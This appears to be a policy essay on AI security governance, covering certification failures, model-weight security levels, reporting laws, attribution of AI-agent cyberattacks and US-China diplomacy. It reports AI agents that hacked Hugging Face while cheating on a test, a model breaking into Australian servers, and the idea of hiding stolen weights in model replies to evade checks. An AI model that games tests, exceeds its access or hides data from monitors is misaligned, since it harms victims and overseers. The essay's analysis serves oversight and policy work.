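Sellers of the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers type their card's PIN, advertised it as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The relevant profile required terminals to resist the addition of a device that records PINs, but the i3300 had a rear compartment with room for one. A criminal needed only to cut a small hole and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried the PINs unencrypted. When researchers asked for the evaluation report, they were refused it, and they could not find out which laboratory had done the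 work. It turned out that a licensed laboratory had examined the terminal, but no government body had reviewed the result. The banks' trade association therefore called the terminal "evaluated" instead of "certified", a distinction few buyers would notice. An AI developer's statement that "outside experts tested the model" raises the same questions about who the experts were, what they reported and who checked their work.

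A certificate can also be accurate but cover the wrong thing. IBM's 4758, a device that protects banks' encryption keys, earned the top grade under a related American standard. It had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But the testers had not examined the banking software that ran on it, and a researcher found that a series of permitted commands to that software could extract the keys. Similarly, an AI company could hold a valid certificate that covers its office network but not the computers on which it trains models.

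Certification is also hard to keep current when software changes. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version, while many vendors issue security patches every month. The strictness of evaluations also varies between countries. Anderson reports that an evaluation in Germany was very demanding and might cost three times as much as one in Hungary, where laboratories were lenient with vendors.

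Complaints about paperwork began early. FCW's *GAO* (2006) reported that the US Government Accountability Office had criticised the American scheme for providing no evidence that it made products more secure. Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) quoted Symantec's director of product certification as saying "we're just going through the motions". In 2014 the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because the benefit did not justify the cost, and limited itself to narrow tests of particular features.

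### Audits of shops that take cards

After widespread fraud, the payment-card industry wrote its own rules, the PCI Data Security Standard, with 12 requirements for businesses that handle card data. An online shop typically hires an approved company to scan its website for known weaknesses, and the largest merchants also hire an assessor. Banks and card companies have good reason to want strict checks because they lose money when thieves steal card details, but the shop pays for the scan and mainly wants to pass it.

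In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested six certification scanners on their own shopping site, to which they could add flaws. None of the scanners fully followed the industry's guidelines, and they certified sites that still had major vulnerabilities. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. A violation does not mean that thieves got in, and the sites might have been worse without any standard, but a shop's certificate is weak evidence that the shop follows the rules.

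Changing who pays would help, but it would not make an evaluator fully independent. American insurers founded a testing laboratory in 1894 because they were paying for fires caused by electric lights, so they had a strong interest in honest results. But Anderson notes that such laboratories get much of their income from testing fees. An evaluator also needs enough time and access. The US Food and Drug Administration allots about half a day of engineering time to a medical device such as an infusion pump, and its engineers review documents without seeing the pump. By comparison, Anderson and his colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops.

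The same questions apply to AI evaluators. For example, OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, so it mattered that the investigators noted any important removals.

### What RAND learned from other industries

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) looked for lessons in seven American regimes that require private organisations to follow security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid and health records. They also reviewed published work and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that a regime needs, and found more security gaps when any of them was weak.

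The first is a body with the authority, money and skill to run the regime. The electricity industry's own standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. American health-privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, but at one point only 60 investigators were enforcing them.

A regime also needs clear security requirements. Detailed rules are easier to check, but they may not suit every site. A rule that every site with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for one laboratory on an open university campus. A rule that sets only the goal, such as keeping strangers away from the chemicals, would let the laboratory lock the building instead. However, judging whether the locks are good enough takes more expertise than checking for a fence.

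The US Department of Defense used to let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The department now requires many contractors to get an outside assessment.

The fourth element is enforcement, through fines, public exposure or the loss of a licence or contract. Regulators in these industries rarely punish, and they usually give an organisation time to correct the problem first. That approach depends on their power to punish organisations that don't correct it. The law authorising the chemical-site rules expired in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them.

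Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for frontier AI. The ratings below are their judgements.

| Option | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | A new law would bind all developers of high-risk models, with inspections, government penetration tests and fines | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers would have to pass an outside assessment before selling to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
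| Industry certification | A consortium of developers would write the rules and remove members that broke them | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Government would share intelligence and expertise, and companies would choose their own practices | Low | Low | None |

Only the first option would bind unwilling developers, and Mitch and colleagues think it has the best chance of producing defences against foreign states. They also warn that strict rules could favour large companies over small ones and slow American developers while Chinese competitors face lighter rules. Approval for federal use would be cheaper, but a developer could avoid it by giving up government customers. It could also cause delays. When the existing approval scheme for cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. The record of the payment-card standard, the closest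 precedent for industry certification, is not encouraging.

The choice depends partly on how dangerous a government thinks frontier AI could become. If it expects a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear accident, the drawbacks of the first option are easier to justify. The evidence does not show which option would work best. Mitch and colleagues had little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were, so they could say more about what made organisations comply than about what kept intruders out. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies.

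### Can a developer keep its model weights?

A developer's claim that its model weights are secure means little unless it specifies which attackers they are secure against. RAND's 2024 study of weight theft therefore defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) restates them roughly as follows.

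| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The last step is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes the attacker at that level as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, methods years ahead of public knowledge, and access that a state has built up over decades.

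To judge which level a developer has reached, an assessor would start by finding every copy of the weights and everyone who can access one. A company might guard its main servers well but leave a copy on a researcher's test machine. The assessor would then look at what a dishonest employee could do alone, how quickly anyone would notice, and whether a red team with resources like the attacker's had tried to steal the weights. If a four-person team failed to get in after three weeks, that would be reasonable evidence of SL2 or SL3 but little evidence of SL5.

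Another useful measure is how long it would take to copy the weights out. If they fill one terabyte, a thief with a connection that carries a gigabyte per second needs about 17 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a megabyte per second, copying them takes about 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The thief could still try to hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies to customers. If checks on those replies meant that only 1 per cent of the traffic could carry hidden data, the theft would take more than three years. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes such checks as a way of moving from SL3 towards SL4. These checks would not stop an insider who walked out with a disk, so a developer would need physical security too.

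Public commitments in 2026 fall well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their model weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and states' untargeted attacks, but not attacks for which a state develops new methods. Anthropic wrote that it expected to need protection against states later. The same review gave Anthropic 10 per cent for setting measurable security thresholds, because the company gave a vague estimate of resources instead of a number that its defences must meet.

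The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although models had leaked in other ways. This is only mildly reassuring, since a developer may not notice a theft and a state would have strong reasons to conceal one. Some of the missing protections, such as secure facilities and hardware supply chains, will take years to build. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting weights against the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

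### Reporting duties

Standards and audits are meant to prevent failures, whereas reporting laws make companies disclose them. California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002. It required organisations to tell residents when somebody had taken their unencrypted personal data, and every other state eventually adopted a similar law. The duty is fairly easy to apply because it concerns a recognisable event and identifiable victims. It works partly by embarrassing organisations. For example, the US health department lists breaches affecting more than 500 people on a public website that critics call the "wall of shame".

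Newer state laws apply the idea to frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

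A shorter reporting deadline gets a warning to other possible victims sooner, but the first report will contain more mistakes, as OpenAI's early account of the July break-in did. A sensible regulator would accept a brief first report and require a fuller one afterwards.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign agency could copy a frontier model's weights and, unless somebody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it under that part of the law. A breach-notification law is stricter, because a company has to report stolen customer records whether or not anyone has misused them. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model also counts only if it results in death or injury. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get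 around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether the July incidents qualified.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if a company fails to notice the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its January 2026 break-in. A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. According to AEI's *Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?*, companies say they will not share information about vulnerabilities without legal protection, because customers, shareholders or a state attorney general could use an admission against them. Since 2015, American companies have had some protection when they share such information with the government. It is hard to protect a company for reporting a flaw without also excusing it for having ignored the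 flaw for years.

Audits partly address this problem, because an auditor can look for incidents that a company missed or chose not to report. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The history of the Common Criteria is a reason to watch how developers choose their auditors and how much of each report the public can see. If auditors check only whether a developer has kept the promises in its own safety framework, the developer with the vaguest framework will pass most easily.

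### What a security audit leaves out

A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may treat security as a "check-the-box" exercise. Staff learn which documents the auditor wants and stop thinking about attackers. This is a fair description of much of the Orange Book's history, but it is a stronger argument against fixed lists than against all standards. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, argues that cybersecurity improved by turning good practice into standards that people could adapt, and she wants AI rules that governments revise as they learn. This approach depends on regulators making the revisions, and an independent review of the chemical-site programme found that its cybersecurity guidance had gone more than ten years without an update.

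A more serious limitation is that a security audit cannot establish how a model will behave. An auditor can find out who can copy the weights, whether test computers are isolated, and whether staff responded to an alert, but a model kept in a perfectly secure building may still give dangerous advice or deceive its users. Even the proposed SL5 standard does not yet include measures specifically for a misaligned model, although many of its defences against foreign states would also help contain one. An audit is therefore good evidence about the company's precautions, but a buyer needs separate tests of the model's behaviour.

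Some safety engineers also think those tests are far too weak. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). Industries such as nuclear power and aviation agree on how much risk to life is acceptable, then require makers to show that a system stays within that limit. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own, and have used talk of an arms race and human extinction to justify lower standards, especially for military AI. They object that technologists are making life-and-death decisions that belong to legislatures. They also warn that a weak military standard could spread to civilian systems, because each field borrows the other's rules.

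Under the older approach, aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flying. Manufacturers therefore calculate the failure rate from the design. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent sensors both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Engineers cannot do this calculation for a language model, because they cannot divide it into parts that fail independently at known rates. Khlaaf and West see this as a reason to keep language models out of systems on which lives depend until someone can show that the models meet the established limits.

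One reply is that a failure limit needs a defined use. An aircraft is built to fly, while a single language model may write poems, check invoices and help to choose military targets. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that experts on genome editing and nanotechnology found it hard to set risk thresholds before they knew how people would use the technology. Microsoft sells general-purpose AI, so it benefits from this view, but the point is sound. It counts more against a single limit for every model than against limits for particular uses, and helping to choose military targets is a specific enough use to have a limit.

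A security specialist would add that "once in a billion hours" describes accidental failures and does not predict how often deliberate misuse will succeed. Strict approval before release also takes time, which worries governments competing with China. Khlaaf and West reply that rushing unreliable systems into the armed forces would itself damage national security.

Safety-critical industries have also had trouble keeping their evaluators independent. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing's engineers do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. Boeing then added software to the 737 Max that could push the nose down based on a reading from only one of two sensors, even though birds and ground crews often damage such sensors. Two crashes killed 346 people. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to read both sensors, and the regulator took back the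 job of checking each new plane.

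## Assessing what AI changes between states

Governments cannot ask a rival's intelligence service for its logs, as an auditor can ask an AI company, so they have to judge what other states are doing with AI from the intrusions they detect, their own spies' reports and public statements. Scholars of international security have studied such judgements for decades. When a new military technology appears, they ask whether a victim could identify the attacker, and whether it could tell spying from preparation for an attack. They also ask how fast leaders would have to respond, and whether rivals could verify each other's compliance with an agreement.

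### Who sent it, and why

Investigators attribute an intrusion by looking at which computers the intruder used, whether the code resembles code from earlier attacks and what hours the operators worked. An intelligence agency may also have information from a source inside the attacker's organisation, which is often the best evidence and the hardest to publish.

Investigators blamed the wrong party for cyberattacks, or nearly did, long before AI. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into a series of American military computers, and officials suspected Iraq. The hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. In 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained planted clues pointing to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence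 officers over the attack.

AI removes some of the usual clues to an attacker's identity. An agent can work at any hour, write code in any style and build new tools for each target. The choice of model reveals little about the attacker's nationality, because anyone can download a Chinese model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. But someone still has to choose the target and pay for computers, and an attacker who uses a commercial model leaves a record with its provider. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists advised governments to include AI agents in their crisis exercises, because attacks by agents could be faster and harder to attribute.

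An attack may also now happen without anyone ordering it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that news of an OpenAI model hacking into Australian government servers broke on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Australia is an American ally, but if the servers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Xi would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody in Washington was responsible.

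Even when investigators know who broke into a network, they may not know why, because espionage and sabotage begin the same way. American officials say a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon has placed malware in power, water and transport networks. According to China-US Focus, General Timothy Haugh, who then led both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said such groups wanted options for disrupting foreign military intervention in a conflict involving China. China denies the accusation. The American interpretation is plausible partly because a water utility has few secrets worth stealing, although a spy might also want to know how a rival's infrastructure works.

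AI could shorten the time between breaking into a network and damaging it. The intruders who cut off power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had been in the electricity companies' networks for more than six months, partly to learn how the equipment worked. An AI agent might learn much faster, and its operator could switch it from copying files to sabotage with a single message. Defenders who find a quiet intruder therefore have less reason to think they can safely watch it for a while.

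### An agent in a power company's network

Suppose two nuclear-armed states have sent warships to a disputed island. Engineers at a power company in one of the states find that an AI agent has mapped their network and obtained a password for the substation controls, but has damaged nothing. Its commands come from a server in the rival's country and resemble the output of a model that a company there has published.

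The figures in this example are invented. Before considering which model the agent used, analysts put the chance that the rival's government sent it at 50 per cent. They then estimate how likely each possible sender would be to use that model.

| Possible author | Chance before considering the model | Chance this author would use the model | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's government | 50% | 60% | 58% |
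| Criminals | 30% | 40% | 23% |
| Another state trying to provoke a conflict | 10% | 80% | 15% |
| Nobody: an agent escaped from a test | 10% | 20% | 4% |

To get the last column, the analysts multiply the two estimates in each row and divide the result by the total for all four rows. For the rival's government, this is 0.30 ÷ 0.52, or about 58 per cent. Identifying the model has barely changed this probability, because other likely authors might also have used the model.

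Suppose the analysts also think that, if the rival did send the agent, there is a 40 per cent chance it was preparing sabotage and a 60 per cent chance it was only spying. The chance that the rival is preparing to cut the power is then about 23 per cent. An adviser who tells the president that the rival "probably did it" is right, but the president may take this to mean that the rival is probably about to cause a blackout. A 23 per cent chance justifies urgent precautions but is a poor basis for retaliation.

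If the president still orders an attack on the server, the server may turn out to belong to a hospital whose computers criminals had hijacked. The rival's leaders would see a hospital's computers fail during a military crisis, with no sign that the attack was meant for anyone else. They might disable the first country's port computers in return, and its president would take this as proof that the rival had planned to attack all along.

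Misjudging the agent's purpose could be just as dangerous. If the agent was only spying, but the president thinks a blackout will cover a landing on the island, the navy may move forward to prevent the landing. The rival's commanders would see the ships approaching and could conclude that they were about to be attacked. If officials instead treat preparation for sabotage as ordinary crime, a naval base could lose power on the day of the landing.

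Automated defences could start an escalation between states before national leaders know about it. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Jiang warns that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

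These experts think leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Their argument is most convincing for nuclear command systems, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons may think it has to use them quickly. In the power company's case, the engineers may have to disconnect the substation controls within minutes, but the president can usually wait, because a blackout would not destroy the country's ability to respond a week later. Governments have also rarely answered cyberattacks with military force, although in most past cases they had time to investigate.

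Jiang proposes a military hotline so that one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The idea resembles the American-Soviet hotline of 1963, which Ruhl (2024) took as a model in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. A hotline works only if somebody answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

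An official who answers another government's question about an attack may also not know the truth. OpenAI took about a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If a foreign government had called Washington during that week to ask whether the agents were American, an official could have said no in good faith and been wrong. "We are checking" would be a better answer, especially if the official also offered to share logs or shut down the suspicious server.

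### What earlier agreements achieved

In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary UN norms for behaviour in cyberspace. The norms include not damaging another country's critical infrastructure and not knowingly letting attackers operate from one's own territory. The UN General Assembly endorsed them that December, the same month as the Ukrainian blackout. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the cyberattack that caused it.

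The norms gave governments a common standard for criticising one another, but no way to establish who had broken it and no penalty for breaking it. A similar norm against AI attacks on power grids would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses. The norm about territory may be more useful for AI. If states agreed to stop harmful AI agents from operating in their data centres once they knew about them, a victim could ask for help without first proving that anyone had ordered the attack.

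The United States and China made a narrower agreement in September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying, because both wanted to continue it. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, so the agreement cannot explain all of it. FireEye also pointed to changes in the Chinese military and to American pressure, including criminal charges against Chinese officers. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

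The agreement still seems to have had better prospects than a general promise to behave responsibly, because it covered one kind of conduct, victims could detect some violations, and the United States had threatened sanctions. An AI agreement might copy those features, but the line between commercial and security spying is harder to draw for AI. A state that steals a frontier model's weights gains both a valuable product and a military tool, and could claim it stole them only for military use.

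Export controls have a different weakness, which is that they can restrict defensive work. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and on technology with military uses. In December 2013 they added controls on tools for creating and operating "intrusion software", mainly to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The new controls also covered technology for developing such software, so a researcher who explained a newly discovered flaw to a foreign software company might need an export licence.

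When the United States published draft rules in May 2015, security companies objected that they might need licences even to share information about a flaw with their own staff abroad. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the controls. The United States dropped its draft, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response. The revised American rules took effect in 2022.

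The controls did have some of the intended effect. In 2016, Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general permission to export outside the European Union. But the drafters had defined the technology by what it did, and because attackers and defenders do many of the same things, the definition also covered defensive work. An AI control that covers any model able to find exploitable flaws would have the same problem. A more sensible approach would be to focus on who is using the model and for what, and to ask defenders to test the wording before it becomes law.

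### What an inspector could count

Inspectors cannot verify a ban on malicious code, because a program that fits on a memory card can be stored almost anywhere. Training a frontier model is easier to observe. A data centre with 100,000 specialised chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would need 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Inspectors could look for such data centres by satellite, check their electricity use and compare the chips inside with manufacturers' sales records.

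However, counting chips would not show what they were being used for. A data centre can be used to train a new model one week and to run an existing one for customers the next. To tell the difference, inspectors would need access to records that companies and governments want to keep secret. They would also have to check data centres abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese customers' access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where those customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

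Once training ends, a model is much more like malicious code. Its weights might fit on a pocket-sized drive, and running one copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train it. A limit on training could slow the arrival of more capable models, but everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it. Better training methods could also produce equally capable models with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

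The developer of a hosted AI model can cut off a user in minutes as long as the model's weights stay on the developer's computers, but nobody can cut off someone who has copied an exploit. This makes controls on access more practical for AI than they were for intrusion software, but only for models whose weights remain secret.

Promises about how armed forces use AI are the hardest to check. A military could show inspectors a system that asks a person for approval, then remove that step after they leave. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two countries could use the phrase for very different levels of automation, including a system that technically leaves a person in control but allows only five seconds to approve an attack. Such promises can still be useful where each side has its own reasons to keep them. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024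 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither had an obvious interest in giving up that control.

### The UN and US-China talks of 2026

The UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive plenary in New York on 20–24 July 2026. The working group it replaced had no mandate to address AI, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, although its final report mentioned the need to secure AI systems. In a transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a speaker lists AI among the issues for the Mechanism to tackle. France and the Paris Peace Forum also held a side event on AI, where the host said no country could fill the gaps in the evidence alone.

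The Mechanism has inherited the 11 norms and the old disagreement about them. Some states want to put the existing norms into practice, while others want binding rules, which Russia called for at the plenary, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any state can block them. States also vetoed 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, and did not have to give reasons. EU Cyber Direct notes that many of those excluded were the network operators and researchers whose knowledge the discussions needed.

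The Mechanism is therefore unlikely to produce a binding AI treaty soon. A more realistic goal is to make its directory of national contacts usable in a crisis. In the power company's case, such a directory would help if the server was in a third country whose officials neither rival knew. Expert groups that advise the plenary are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

Talks between the United States and China have produced more specific promises. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue, the first between the two governments since May 2024, as Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate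 to reduce urgent AI risks*.

After their September summit in Washington, the United States and China announced another round of talks by November and a communication channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese version referred to AI. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call.

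Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular, narrowly scoped meetings, based on a forum in which the two countries' militaries discuss encounters at sea. Regular meetings would let officials practise using the channel and agree on what to report. The meetings would need staff who can evaluate models and have authority to act. Without such staff, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process", according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. China's foreign ministry has made its arms-control department responsible for AI, while in Washington several agencies share the responsibility.

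AI companies would also have to be involved, because they may learn about an incident before their governments do. Before the summit, anonymous sources described an American proposal for AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. In the July break-in, OpenAI received early warnings and let its test continue, so relying on self-policing alone would be risky.

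Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI.

Describing the agreement, Bessent first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The second wording leaves a gap, because an automated counterattack on one server might not count as major, even though it could start the escalation in the power company's case. AsiaOne also reports that Bessent wanted American labs to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.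 Both governments may sincerely want to avoid an accidental war, but competition gives each a reason to conceal what its systems can do.

### The June export-control order

The United States also tried acting alone. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other models had them too.

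The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters telling a company it needs a licence, often to stop it from selling chips to a particular Chinese buyer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order was also legally novel, because the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department may not already have had that power.

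The order showed how quickly a government can restrict a hosted model, but it repeated the main mistake of the intrusion-software controls by cutting off defenders along with possible attackers. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to other security tools that look for flaws. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, DW reported. The Wassenaar members had taken four years to agree on exemptions for defenders, so this correction was fast, but American hospitals and utilities could not have planned for either decision.

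Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A review might have identified the effect on defenders beforehand, though it would have taken time. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but said it wanted a transparent process with a technical basis. The company had a commercial interest in getting its models back, but without published evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the danger justified the order.

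### Options for countries without frontier models

The order immediately affected countries that depend on American AI. Nine days earlier, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026) had considered what these countries could do. Anthropic was then giving an early version of Mythos to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations so they could secure important systems. Britain's AI Security Institute had access, but most governments did not.

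A middle power could align with the United States or China, perhaps by trading data or energy for access to advanced models. Chatham House, a British think tank, says this can bring real benefits but warns that it does not guarantee access in a crisis. The June order confirmed the warning, because it made no general exception for allies.

Chatham House prefers coordination among middle powers. These countries could strengthen an existing network that includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya so that members share warnings and send teams to help one another. They could also negotiate as a group with AI companies, which need customers' trust and would suffer from a widespread disruption. Coordination would not give them their own frontier model. Models with published weights are a partial substitute, because a country can run them on its own computers and no foreign government can have them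 switched off, but they trail the best closed models by several months.

The think tank also suggests that Switzerland, Singapore and Britain could host private channels for an AI-related cyber crisis. In the power company's case, a Singaporean official whom both rivals trusted could pass on a message that one side was still investigating, even if its leaders were not answering the hotline. The official would need to have built that trust before the crisis began.

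## Choosing and weighing expert advice

A leader who has to respond to an intruder in a power network, or decide whether a company may release an AI model, cannot personally check most of the technical claims and must depend on specialists, who disagree with one another. One way to handle this is to ask many specialists the same questions and look at the spread of answers. Researchers have recently done this twice on a large scale.

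### A survey of national security practitioners

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked people who work on national security what they expect from AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, all based in the United States. The respondents included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council, and 87 per cent had worked for the US government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July. Hugging Face announced its break-in the next day, so the answers predate the July disclosures.

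The median respondent gave a 33 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, with clusters towards both ends. Some of this spread may come from the wording. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked another company for several days without anyone ordering it, so on a loose reading AI has already operated outside human control and the answer is now 100 per cent. Someone who took the phrase to mean that people permanently lose the ability to stop AI could reasonably answer 10 per cent.

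Most respondents did not equate loss of control with disaster. Only 26 per cent thought there was at least a one in ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe before 2050 that kills over ten million people.

The summaries of the survey are less precise than its tables. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), an account of the launch event, Tkeshelashvili says respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. But half of them put the probability at no more than one in three. According to the report's foreword, a majority put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That majority is about 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers about both the risk and the acceptable level. Many others said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable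 level.

The cybersecurity chapter was optional, and 42 people answered it. Of these, 57 per cent, or about 24 people, expected AI to favour attackers in the near term. Cybersecurity Dive reported the percentage without the number of respondents. Even if IST had drawn them at random, the true figure for the whole profession could be from about 42 to 71 per cent. The report describes the people who answered the chapter as mostly cybersecurity experts, although only 16 per cent of all survey respondents, about 18 people, named cybersecurity as a main area of expertise.

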